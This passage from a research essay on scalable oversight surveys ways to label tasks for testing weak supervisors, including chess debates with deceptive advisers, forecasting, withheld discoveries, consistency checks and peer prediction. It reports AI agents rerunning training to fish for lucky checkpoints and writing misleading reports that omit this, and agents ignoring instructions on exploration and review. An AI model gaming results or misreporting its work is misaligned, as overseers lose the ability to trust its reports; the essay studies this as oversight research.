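The player had also misread chess notation at least once and moved the wrong pawn. The organiser said this confusion and the three-hour limit had distorted the result. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people who supervise advanced AI will also be confused and short of time, and that anticipating such errors is part of an adviser's job. Others replied that a beginner who can't read the notation would lose even with three honest advisers, in which case the game provides no evidence about deception.

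Both sides have a point, and a control game with the same player, opponent and time limit but three honest advisers would have settled the matter. If the player still lost, the notation and the time limit would be enough to explain the defeat, whereas if the player won, the deceivers were responsible. The results of two games with different players and advisers are consistent with almost any view of how supervision changes as the skill gap grows.

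### A design with one club player and two advisers

A more controlled experiment could drop full games and use single positions, with an engine as the source of the labels:

1. **Choose the positions.** Researchers take positions from recent games and run a strong engine on each for a long time. They keep those where the best move is at least 200 centipawns better than some plausible alternative, and where a second engine of a different design agrees. A subset with six pieces or fewer gets exact labels from an endgame table.
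2. **Check that the supervisor needs help.** A blunder that any club player would notice is no test of oversight. Researchers can screen for this with a model of human play, then confirm it by having some club players choose moves without advice.
3. **Brief the advisers.** One adviser argues for the best move and the other for the losing alternative, in random order. Both get their supporting lines from an engine set to a chosen strength, and a language model turns the lines into an argument.
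4. **Collect the decisions.** The supervisor writes down a move before hearing any advice. After questioning the advisers a limited number of times, they either keep that move or take one of the two recommendations. Miller and colleagues suggested this rule because it shows whether the advice changed anything.
5. **Score the loss.** The score is the evaluation of the best move minus the evaluation of the chosen one. Researchers compare the average loss with that of unaided players and of players with only one adviser.

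In the screening step, a weakened engine is a poor substitute for a club player. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead Stockfish could search and tested how well it predicted human moves. The strongest versions predicted best for players at almost every level, including weak ones, so the weakened versions did not make weak players' mistakes. The researchers also trained nine versions of their own program, Maia, on human games, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each version predicts best for players near its own band. Maia can flag positions where a player rated 1500 is likely to go wrong, but it can't be the supervisor because it can't read an argument.

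The large margin in the first step protects the labels from errors in the engine's evaluations. Suppose the engine's evaluation of each move is typically off by 50 centipawns, with independent errors. The difference between two moves is then typically off by about 71 (50 × √2). If the true difference is 30 centipawns, the engine will rank the two moves wrongly about a third of the time. If the true difference is 200, it will rank them wrongly in about one in 400 positions.

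The experiment mainly requires people's time. At ten minutes per position, the 550 or so judgements needed to tell 75% accuracy from 80% would take about 92 hours for each method. Using language models as supervisors would save people's time, and researchers already test groups of them on engine-graded moves. For example, in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four AI agents discuss four candidate moves and vote, and measured how many centipawns each choice lost. But *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* reports that base models choose moves at random in unfamiliar positions. A language model therefore has no fixed chess level, and researchers would have to measure its unaided loss on the same positions.

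### One position in numbers

*AI debate*, a follow-up post on the same forum, contains a position that fits this design. White has to choose a move, and the author plays two advisers, at least one of them deceptive. Adviser C recommends h3, a quiet pawn move that protects another pawn. Adviser D recommends h4, which prepares an attack. The table converts the engine's evaluations from pawns to centipawns and winning chances.

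| Move | Recommended by | Evaluation | Loss | White's winning chance | Loss in winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | Adviser C (honest) | +200 | 0 | 67.6% | 0 |
| g5 or Kh1 | Neither | 0 | 200 | 50.0% | 17.6 points |
| h4 | Adviser D (deceptive) | −200 | 400 | 32.4% | 35.2 points |

One reader, who estimated their rating at about 1450, questioned both advisers at length and chose h4 with 75% confidence. If that confidence had been justified, the expected loss would have been 0.25 × 400 = 100 centipawns, but the actual loss was 400. A supervisor who would play g5 without help loses 200, so in this position following an adviser reduces the expected loss only if the supervisor picks the right adviser more than half the time.

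Afterwards, the reader said they would never have found the refutation of h4 in a real game. The honest adviser didn't point it out because the advisers only answered the reader's questions, and the reader never asked adviser C about the crucial reply. The result might have been different if each adviser had been allowed to attack the other's recommendation. The same design could be used to make many such comparisons between oversight methods.

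Another position in the same post shows why the margin matters. Three readers, one of them rated 2100, chose the move the engine ranked lower. The author conceded that the two moves were close in strength, so the readers' choices are hardly evidence that they were misled.

Equal centipawn losses can also correspond to different losses in winning chance. A drop from +800 to +400 is a loss of 400 centipawns, the same as choosing h4 over h3, but it lowers the winning chance only from 95.0% to 81.3%. Loss in winning chance is the better score for an oversight experiment because it gives less weight to mistakes in games that are already nearly won.

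### Where the engine is wrong

The error estimate for the large margin assumed small, independent errors, but engines also make large, consistent ones. The clearest case is in Go, where researchers in 2022 and 2023 trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a program stronger than any professional. The adversary won almost all of its games against KataGo, although it otherwise played badly enough for amateurs to beat it. It lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded the ring, while KataGo kept evaluating the position as won until it was too late. A strong amateur learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

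If KataGo had supplied the gold labels for those positions, a supervisor who saw the danger would have been marked wrong. Such positions are rare in ordinary games, so they would barely affect an average over randomly chosen ones. The risk is much greater if an adviser can choose the positions, or if developers train the adviser on the engine's score, because training can then find positions the engine misjudges, as it did for the Go adversary. In the design above, the researchers pick the positions and the advisers never see the engine's score for their arguments, which removes most of that risk.

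Chess engines have weaknesses too. *Diversifying AI* (2023) collected 15 puzzles designed to be hard for modern engines, including one by the physicist Roger Penrose, and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found contradictions in engines' evaluations. Requiring two engines to agree catches some of these errors, but not those that both engines make.

### What a game leaves out

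Even a perfect engine grades moves on a single scale, which assumes strong play afterwards. Miller and colleagues point out that some drawn positions are much harder than others for a human opponent to defend, so good practical advice depends on human psychology as well as on the value of the position. If the best move requires ten precise follow-ups, a club player may do better with a simpler move that the engine scores slightly lower. An adviser who recommends the simpler move for that reason is helping, but the advice counts as a small error by the engine's score. The problem is worse for research plans and policy decisions, where the advisers and the supervisor may also disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

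The engine also can't grade the argument for a move. Researchers can add language to the task, but the engine can still score only the move. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), for example, a language model picks a move after reading an expert's description of a strategy. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) uses a language model to grade written explanations for false claims about the board, mistaken chess concepts and readability. The grader is given Stockfish's evaluation and an automatic check of the main line for blunders, so the engine helps check the moves in the explanation, but a model still judges the reasoning. A supervisor who accepts a right move for a bad reason gets full credit from the engine, as with labels that mark only the final answer to a maths problem.

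Chess is also unusual in that advisers with enough time can settle an argument by playing it out, and a deceptive adviser loses. One of the forum's commenters noted that such test games are hard to forbid, because a debate in which one adviser names a reply and the other names the answer to it is already a game. Limiting the number of exchanges restores some of the difficulty, but the supervisor still knows that every disagreement comes down to a sequence of legal moves. A dispute about whether an AI system's safety assessment is sound can't be played out to a result.

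Finally, the rules of chess fix the goal in advance, so an experiment on chess can measure whether a supervisor detects a stronger system's false claims about how to reach that goal, but not whether the system understood it. In the sandwiching example of medical advice, by contrast, the non-clinicians have to convey what good advice would be, and a capable model can fail by pursuing something slightly different.

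## Can later events, recorded facts or withheld discoveries supply the labels?

Proof checkers and game engines can only grade answers in areas with exact rules. Many questions have no such rules, but something more reliable than a judge's opinion still settles them. A new drug either lowers blood pressure in a trial or it doesn't. Labels of this sort come from three sources:

- An event or an experiment provides the answer after the supervisor has given a judgement.
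- Somebody wrote the answer down while creating the data, as the author of a text or the taker of a photograph can.
- Researchers have found the answer, but the student hasn't seen it, because they published it after the student's training data ended or haven't published it at all.

### Forecasts and experiments

Forecasts keep the label hidden better than any answer key. If a supervisor records a judgement in March about an event in June, nobody can leak the answer or tune the method to it, provided researchers fix the method in March and report every forecast they registered. Forecasts can also test a student that is better than every human forecaster, because nobody needs to understand its reasoning to see what happened in June.

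But an outcome is a poor label for a probability. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a supervisor who says 70% is right, yet three times in ten the event won't happen. Forecasters usually deal with this by averaging a score over many events. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

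q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The q(1 − q) part is luck that no forecaster can remove, and the (p − q)² part is the penalty for a wrong probability. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 60% scores 0.22. The average difference is only 0.01, while the difference on a single event has a standard deviation of about 0.09 because of luck. It therefore takes about 340 events for the average difference to reach two standard errors. An oversight method that brings every forecast ten points closer to the true probability would be a big improvement, but researchers would need hundreds of resolved questions to detect it.

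The events also have to be separate. The outcomes of ten questions about the same election tend to be correlated, and if the correlation within each group of ten is 0.5, 340 questions carry only as much information as about 60 independent ones.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute suggest separately measuring how well agents forecast sets of correlated events, because anyone who assesses the safety of an AI system has to combine many findings that could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all rest on one assumption, and only the failure of that assumption can mislead them, the chance is 20%. A forecaster could get each study's probability exactly right and still be wrong about the combination by a factor of two million.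 Testing forecasters only on single events would never reveal this error, so some questions have to cover several events at once.

Researchers can run experiments instead of waiting for events. One strong system could argue that a compound will bind to a protein and another that it won't, and a laboratory could test the supervisor's verdict. Negative results need more care than positive ones, because a botched experiment can also produce one. Experiments on AI models are probably the most practical choice. In the automated weak-to-strong study, a single training run took under two hours. Supervisors could predict which of two training methods will score higher, and 340 such questions, at two runs each, would need at most about 1,400 hours of computing.

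The delay is a much bigger problem for the questions that matter most. Predicting whether an AI system will behave well once it has wide access to other computers is also forecasting, but the event that resolves the forecast may be the harm that the supervisor was supposed to prevent. Physicists could safely be wrong for decades about the aether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, until experiments and relativity corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has no equally safe way to learn from its errors. Even with harmless questions, a model tested on forecasts about next year will be out of date by the time the labels arrive. Most experiments would therefore have to use events a few days or weeks away, and the researchers would have to argue that good judgement about next week carries over to the next decade.

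### Facts recorded at the source

Facts that have already been recorded can supply labels without delay. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) used blog posts whose writers had stated their own gender. Each question paired a man's post with a woman's, and the task was to say which was more likely to be the man's. The labels don't depend on anyone's ability to infer gender from writing, because the bloggers knew their own gender.

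On this task, five annotators labelled 100 test pairs and got 60% right, when guessing would give 50%. On 48 other pairs, which the researchers used as examples for the model, human accuracy was 53.8%. A language model reached 80% both when it learned from gold labels and when it learned from ones it had produced itself, by searching for a set of labels that fit together and don't contradict each other. It did worse with the human labels as examples. The sampling error on the 60% is about five points, too small to explain the 20-point gap between people and the model.

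This is a strong example of a task beyond human competence that still has trustworthy labels, and it takes almost no effort to score. I see three reasons to be careful with it.

Some bloggers may have lied about their gender. If 3% of them did, about 6% of the pairs would contain two authors of the same gender and have no right answer. A man who posed as a woman may also have tried to write like one. A student misled by the imitation would agree with the false label, and this shared error would inflate its score.

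Nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy, either. A blog post may not contain enough information to identify its author's gender, whereas a mathematical claim itself determines whether it is true. The labels give a reliable score, but they don't show whether the model's 80% is close to the limit or far below it.

The model's advantage also probably comes from many small regularities in word choice, which it may be unable to turn into an argument a person can check. Debate could fail on this task and still work well on problems that break down into steps. A research plan is more like those problems, so I wouldn't put much weight on a ranking of oversight methods based only on tasks like this one.

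Researchers can make similar tasks whenever somebody recorded the answer at the time, such as the date of a letter or the place where a photograph was taken. They can also create the facts themselves. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from AI, tries to find them. The first team's records then show where the errors are, including any too subtle for a reviewer to spot.

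These records cover only planted errors. If the second team finds a genuine mistake that nobody planted, the finding counts as a false alarm until someone investigates. An agent that hides an error on request also knows it is an error, but Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that neither the agent nor the reviewers recognise.

### Research finished after the training cutoff

Bowkis and colleagues propose using research projects that finished after a language model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. These projects involved hard judgements, such as which experiment to run next and what a puzzling result meant. People now know how the projects turned out, but the outcomes aren't in the model's training data.

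They suggest several experiments with this material. Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records of a half-finished project, and compare how it continues with what the human team did. Non-experts could try to solve the completed problems with help from agents, using different ways of organising the team and reviewing the work. Researchers could also test which kinds of training improve an agent's research judgement, using older models because an earlier training cutoff leaves more finished research to test on. However, older models are weaker, and so less like the systems that people will have trouble supervising.

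A finished research project provides less reliable labels than a proof. Its conclusions may be wrong, so findings that other groups have replicated make better labels. The project also provides labels only for the approach the researchers took. If an agent suggests a different experiment, nobody knows whether it would work until somebody runs it.

### Matching a method the agents had not seen

One way around this problem is to use the discovery as a standard and let the agents reach it by any method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. The withheld discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method that a human team published in January 2026.

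Developers often train models on code and maths with a single score per attempt, typically pass or fail. But a failed program also produces error messages that show what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes SDPO, a method that turns these messages into a detailed training signal without a separate teacher model.

Epoch gave two agents 3,000 hours of GPU time each, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. The result is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieved:

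(agent's method − existing method) ÷ (SDPO − existing method)

This score has the same form as PGR, with the human discovery in place of the strong ceiling. An agent that found a different but equally good method would score 100%.

| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full text of the paper provided | Below SDPO |
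| GPT-6 Astra | Memorised from training data | Highest score of any agent, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably in training data | Tried SDPO, gave it up, ended below it |

The researchers had to make judgements even here. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs to benefit from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". When Owen and Bye compared methods at equal training time and left out the gains from rerunning, Sol's share fell to 15%. The remaining gain seemed to come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's claimed improvement was only random noise.

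The test measured how well agents do research, and no weak supervisor took part. But both agents wrote reports that made weak methods look successful and new, although nobody had asked them to mislead. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Such reports are otherwise hard to get for an oversight experiment. A supervisor could judge one with the help of debate or critique, and researchers could then retrain the method with fresh random seeds to see if the claimed gain holds up.

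### Asking the original authors

Other research questions have no numerical result to beat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then had people who wrote that paper review what the agent wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation.

They used two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data going into a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was set up for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for 120 hours, plus a 24-hour extension. The authors gave the agent's persona paper a 2 ("Reject") and its paper on tables a 1 ("Strong Reject"), on a scale from 1 to 6.

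The agents had no serious trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken GPU environments and found a few minor results that interested the authors. But they dropped good hypotheses after small, weak tests. The persona agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's essay on the study, adds that the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to get their work reviewed.

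Kirgis and colleagues had good reasons not to use ordinary blind peer review. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If both committees had the same chance of error on every paper and erred independently, each was right only about 85% of the time. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the acceptances, which again selects on the score. An author who has spent months on the question is a much better judge than an ordinary reviewer.

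Still, the label in this design comes from that author's judgment, which the withheld discovery improves but doesn't replace. The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way, so they might have given a good answer of a different kind less credit than it deserved. Kirgis and colleagues list the lack of an objective ground truth among the study's limitations.

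Two questions is also a very small sample. Two rejections out of two are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 78%. Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a weak accept or better, and at that rate two rejections would happen about half the time. The scores and detailed reviews are more informative than the count, and a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in similar ways, so I think the result is probably right about those models. But a test this small would be of little use for deciding whether one oversight method is five points better than another.

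Another problem for an oversight experiment is that this set contains no good papers. The agents could ask an AI reviewer to assess their drafts, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. That agrees with the authors' verdict, but because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The obvious fix is to have the same reviewer also assess the original human papers, rewritten so that style doesn't reveal which is which. The agents also had access to a more lenient reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight in their final reports.

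### How long a discovery stays hidden

SDPO became public in January 2026. By the time Epoch published its results in October, OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that had probably been trained on the paper. The persona paper is now also public. A withheld discovery therefore works as a test for a few months, and new models make old questions unusable about as fast as researchers can write replacements.

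Contamination is also easy to mistake for progress. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in Epoch's test. The model's report never mentioned SDPO, and the researchers could tell that it knew the method partly because it had searched the starting code for the name. A model that had learned the idea without the name would have seemed to invent the method itself. Unpublished work is safer, but the question's writers know the answer and can hint at it through their wording. The agent also learns that the question has an answer, which researchers at the frontier often don't know.

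A much earlier cutoff would help with the shortage of cases. According to *"It's Soon"* (Free Press Journal, October 2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hassabis means it as a test for artificial general intelligence, but such a model would also be useful for oversight research, because more than a century of discoveries and events would be new to it and all of them already have labels.

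For example, Einstein calculated in 1911 that the Sun should bend passing starlight by about 0.83 seconds of arc. The finished theory gave about twice that, and photographs of an eclipse in 1919 favoured the larger figure. Strong systems could argue for each value in front of a supervisor who has never heard of the eclipse. No living physicist could serve as the supervisor, so a smaller model with the same training cutoff would have to. The main practical difficulty is the training data. There is far less text from before 1911, which would probably make the models weaker, and later reprints, footnotes and misdated scans could reveal the answer.

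Even a perfect version of this test would use a discovery that people have made and other people have checked. Like the clinician's knowledge in ordinary sandwiching, the discovery is beyond the supervisor but not beyond humanity, though here the supervisor lacks it because it was made later, rather than from a lack of medical training. Good results would still have to be extrapolated to problems beyond the best humans. A discovery that an AI system made first would go beyond what the best humans had found. One example is the origin of the NIST curve seeds, which models whose training data ends before October 2026 haven't seen. But people trust that answer because anyone can recompute it, so the label comes from a machine check.

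## What can be learned with no gold labels at all?

Some questions have no checker, engine or recorded answer, and no event will settle them in time. A supervisor can still compare a system's answers with each other, with other systems' answers, or with the few things specialists are sure of. Researchers have built several tests on such comparisons. Each relies on an assumption instead of a gold label, and fails where that assumption is false.

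### Looking for contradictions

A football team can't be more likely to win the World Cup than to survive the group stage. If a model's forecasts break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, and anyone can see that without knowing how the team will do. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* applies this idea to chess, forecasting and law. The researchers ask a model questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then look for answers that break that relation.

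For chess they used Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any person. It rates a position from −1 (a sure loss for the player to move) to 1 (a sure win). Some changes to a position should not affect a player's prospects:

| Change | Positions tested | Rating differs by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board that has no pawns or castling | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
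| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In one contradiction, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8, but after that move it gave Black a 0% chance. The estimate assumes the best play from both sides, so the best move should leave it unchanged. Either 68% was far too high or Black had a better move. The rook move was a blunder that gave White a chance to force checkmate. A beginner could have noticed that the two numbers conflict without being able to find the blunder.

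These rates come from ordinary or randomly generated positions. A program that evolved positions towards larger contradictions found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Language models from 2023 were far less consistent when forecasting. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation, meaning one above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first check, a violation is strong if the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

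| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall do so over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. The legal tests used the rule that a longer criminal record should never help a defendant. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide bail for 1,560 suspects and then altered the records. In 78 cases (5%), the model had refused bail but granted it when the suspect's record was worse. This rule is a moral judgement that nearly everyone shares, not a law of logic. For a more contested judgement, people might disagree about whether the model had contradicted itself.

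Fixing one kind of contradiction doesn't reliably fix the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out each question's opposite and answer both together, strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the rewording check and from 58.8% to 68.6% on the Bayes' rule check. A supervisor who trains a model to pass a known list of checks therefore learns little about whether it would pass others.

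### Are consistent answers more likely to be right?

Contradictions would be more useful if they also showed how accurate a model is overall. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they do, using questions about events that had already happened but were too recent to be in the models' training data.

They measured inconsistency in terms of betting. Suppose a forecaster gives two rival parties a 60% chance each of winning the same election. A bettor could sell a ticket that pays $1 on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out at most $1. The measure is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee in this way, calculated for a market with a particular pricing rule. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts p and r, it is

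−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

This is zero when p + r = 1 and about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this check on 58% of the pairs made from questions on forecasting sites.

They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, which penalizes inaccurate probabilities. Over all ten of their checks, the correlation was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. The models' error rates on MMLU, an ordinary exam benchmark, also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may exist only because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A second measure of inconsistency had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

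The individual checks varied widely in how well consistency tracked accuracy. A check on conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. The check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on one set but −0.36 on the news questions, where more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The researchers could tell which checks were informative only by comparing them with known outcomes.

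Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until a bettor could no longer profit from contradictions among them. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording, but its forecasts are useless.

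Repeating a question has a similar weakness. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and financial reports, then asked them again with changes such as reordered options, new wording or irrelevant extra text. Answers that varied were wrong about 34% of the time, compared with about 6% for answers that stayed largely the same. Variation is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer. But the models answered most questions consistently, so 60% of the wrong answers were among the consistent ones. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so asking again would not have exposed the error.

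### Ruling out one answer

People who can't solve a problem can sometimes rule out some answers. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from statements like this.

Each multiple-choice question has K options, and each option falls in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the question has an ordinary gold label, and if the specialist says no, it has one ruled-out answer. Because the specialist was chosen at random, the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong options.

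Let A be the model's accuracy. The model never gives the ruled-out answer when it is right. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, its answer is the ruled-out one with probability 1 ÷ (K − 1). The rate r at which the model gives the ruled-out answer is therefore

r = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1), which rearranges to A = 1 − (K − 1)r

With four options and a rate of 5%, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. The formula holds even if the model strongly prefers one tempting wrong answer, because the specialist's field was chosen without regard to which answers are tempting.

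A label that rules out one wrong answer carries less information than a gold label, so researchers need more of them to estimate accuracy with the same precision. They need 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A times as many, where K is the number of answer options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.4 times as many for four options and 85% accuracy, but 65 times as many for 16 options and 22% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on four multiple-choice benchmarks, using two different prompts on one of them. With enough ruled-out answers to match the precision of 300 gold labels (120 on the smallest benchmark), the estimates were between two and just over four points from the score on the full answer key. With only 300 ruled-out answers on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, the standard deviation across three runs was 12.5 points. Combining ruled-out answers with gold labels worked better,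 giving estimates within a point of the full-key score in four of the five comparisons.

They also used the estimate to guide training. Two automated systems searched for better ways of organising AI agents, using the estimate as their score instead of true accuracy. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. For each system, the researchers tried both the raw rate and the corrected estimate as the score and reported the better result, so part of the lead may be luck.

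No specialist took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the ruled-out answers from existing answer keys, drawing them evenly as the formula requires. The results confirm the algebra and show how noisy the estimates are, but they don't show how well real specialists would follow the procedure.

The estimate goes badly wrong if specialists don't choose evenly among the wrong options when ruling one out. Suppose the model is 85% accurate on four-option questions and 80% of its mistakes fall on one tempting option. If specialists always rule out that option, perhaps because it seems the most useful one to exclude, the model will give the ruled-out answer 12% of the time, and the formula will estimate its accuracy at 64%. If they always rule out an absurd option that attracts 5% of the mistakes, the estimate will be nearly 98%.

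Errors by the specialists also matter more than they would in an ordinary answer key. If 2% of the ruled-out answers in this example are actually correct, the rate rises from 5% to 6.6% and the estimate drops from 85% to about 80%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and they point to variants of the method that address some of these problems.

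A more basic limit is that the method relies on the specialists together knowing the answer. If researchers asked all of them about the same question, the only option that none of them ruled out would be a gold label. The method saves a lot of expensive expert time and makes it possible to evaluate a model on questions that no single person can answer, but it doesn't extend to questions that the whole panel together couldn't answer.

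### Ranking models by how well they predict each other

Peer prediction, an idea from economics, needs no specialists. In slides on their work, Qiu, Carroll and Allen explain it with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 until it is back where it started. How many times does it turn? Most people say three, the ratio of the radii, but the right answer is four because travelling around the large circle adds a turn.

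The people who set a puzzle on the 1982 SAT, the American college entrance exam, thought the answer was three, but it is four. A majority vote would also pick three. Someone who knows the answer is four can usually guess that other people will say three, while someone who believes it is three will expect everyone else to agree. The person who answered four therefore predicts the other's answer more accurately, so an observer who can't solve the puzzle can use their predictions to tell which of them knows more.

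Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted an existing version of the mechanism to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model called the expert, which can be much weaker, then scores them in three steps:

1. The expert estimates how likely it is that participant T would give the answer that T actually gave.
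2. The expert reads participant S's answer and makes the estimate again.
3. S's reward is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

If S's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, S earns ln 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, S loses the same amount. Every participant takes every role, and its score is its average reward as S. Experts can also earn rewards for accurate probabilities, which gives them a reason to be honest too.

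Qiu and colleagues rely on a theorem that honesty is an equilibrium under this scoring. If everyone else reports honestly, no participant can expect to gain by lying, and no other equilibrium gives higher expected scores. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely. The researchers themselves proved a second theorem, which shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when starting beliefs differ, if the participants and experts are numerous and come from the same population.

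The guarantee is about models reporting what they believe, and their beliefs may be false. If every participant believes that the circle turns three times, they will all honestly report three. The theorems also cover only one participant lying on its own, not several who coordinate.

In the slides, Qiu and colleagues point out a gap that seems especially important for supervising systems beyond human competence. If one participant knows something that nobody else knows, revealing it doesn't help the expert predict anyone else's answer, so the participant earns no reward for it. Those unique insights are what people would most want from a superhuman system. The researchers propose using a group so large and diverse that no participant can be sure it is the only one to know something, but they describe this as more of a heuristic than a solution.

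In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters and no gold labels. The model regained most of its lost accuracy. The same training worked less well with ratings from an ordinary AI judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

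In other tests, Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, an ordinary judge was worse than random guessing at telling the two versions apart. Peer prediction still worked when the participant was more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it got better as the gap grew. They suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and so relies more on the answers it reads, which means peer prediction penalizes misleading answers more.

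This pattern reverses when the expert is close in size to the participants. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the correctness of answers by participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Scores unrelated to correctness would have a correlation of 0.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Ordinary AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
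| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. But the correlation for the largest expert is negative, which is a serious problem because it means wrong answers tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on a few tasks with known answers and picking the best. This is sensible, but peer prediction then needs gold labels when a supervisor most needs to know whether to trust it.

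How well the method works also depends on the subject. When the researchers averaged scores over whole subjects, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that models' background beliefs differ less on scientific subjects. If so, the method is weakest on the kind of judgement that machine checkers can't handle either.

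The number of deceptive participants also matters. In a group of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the method penalised a single deceiver but rewarded deceivers when they made up half the group or more. With a 360-million-parameter expert, it still favoured honesty on average with two deceivers, and results were mixed with three. Copies of one model trained the same way could easily all share a tendency to deceive, so a supervisor shouldn't count on an honest majority.

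### Working out accuracy from agreement

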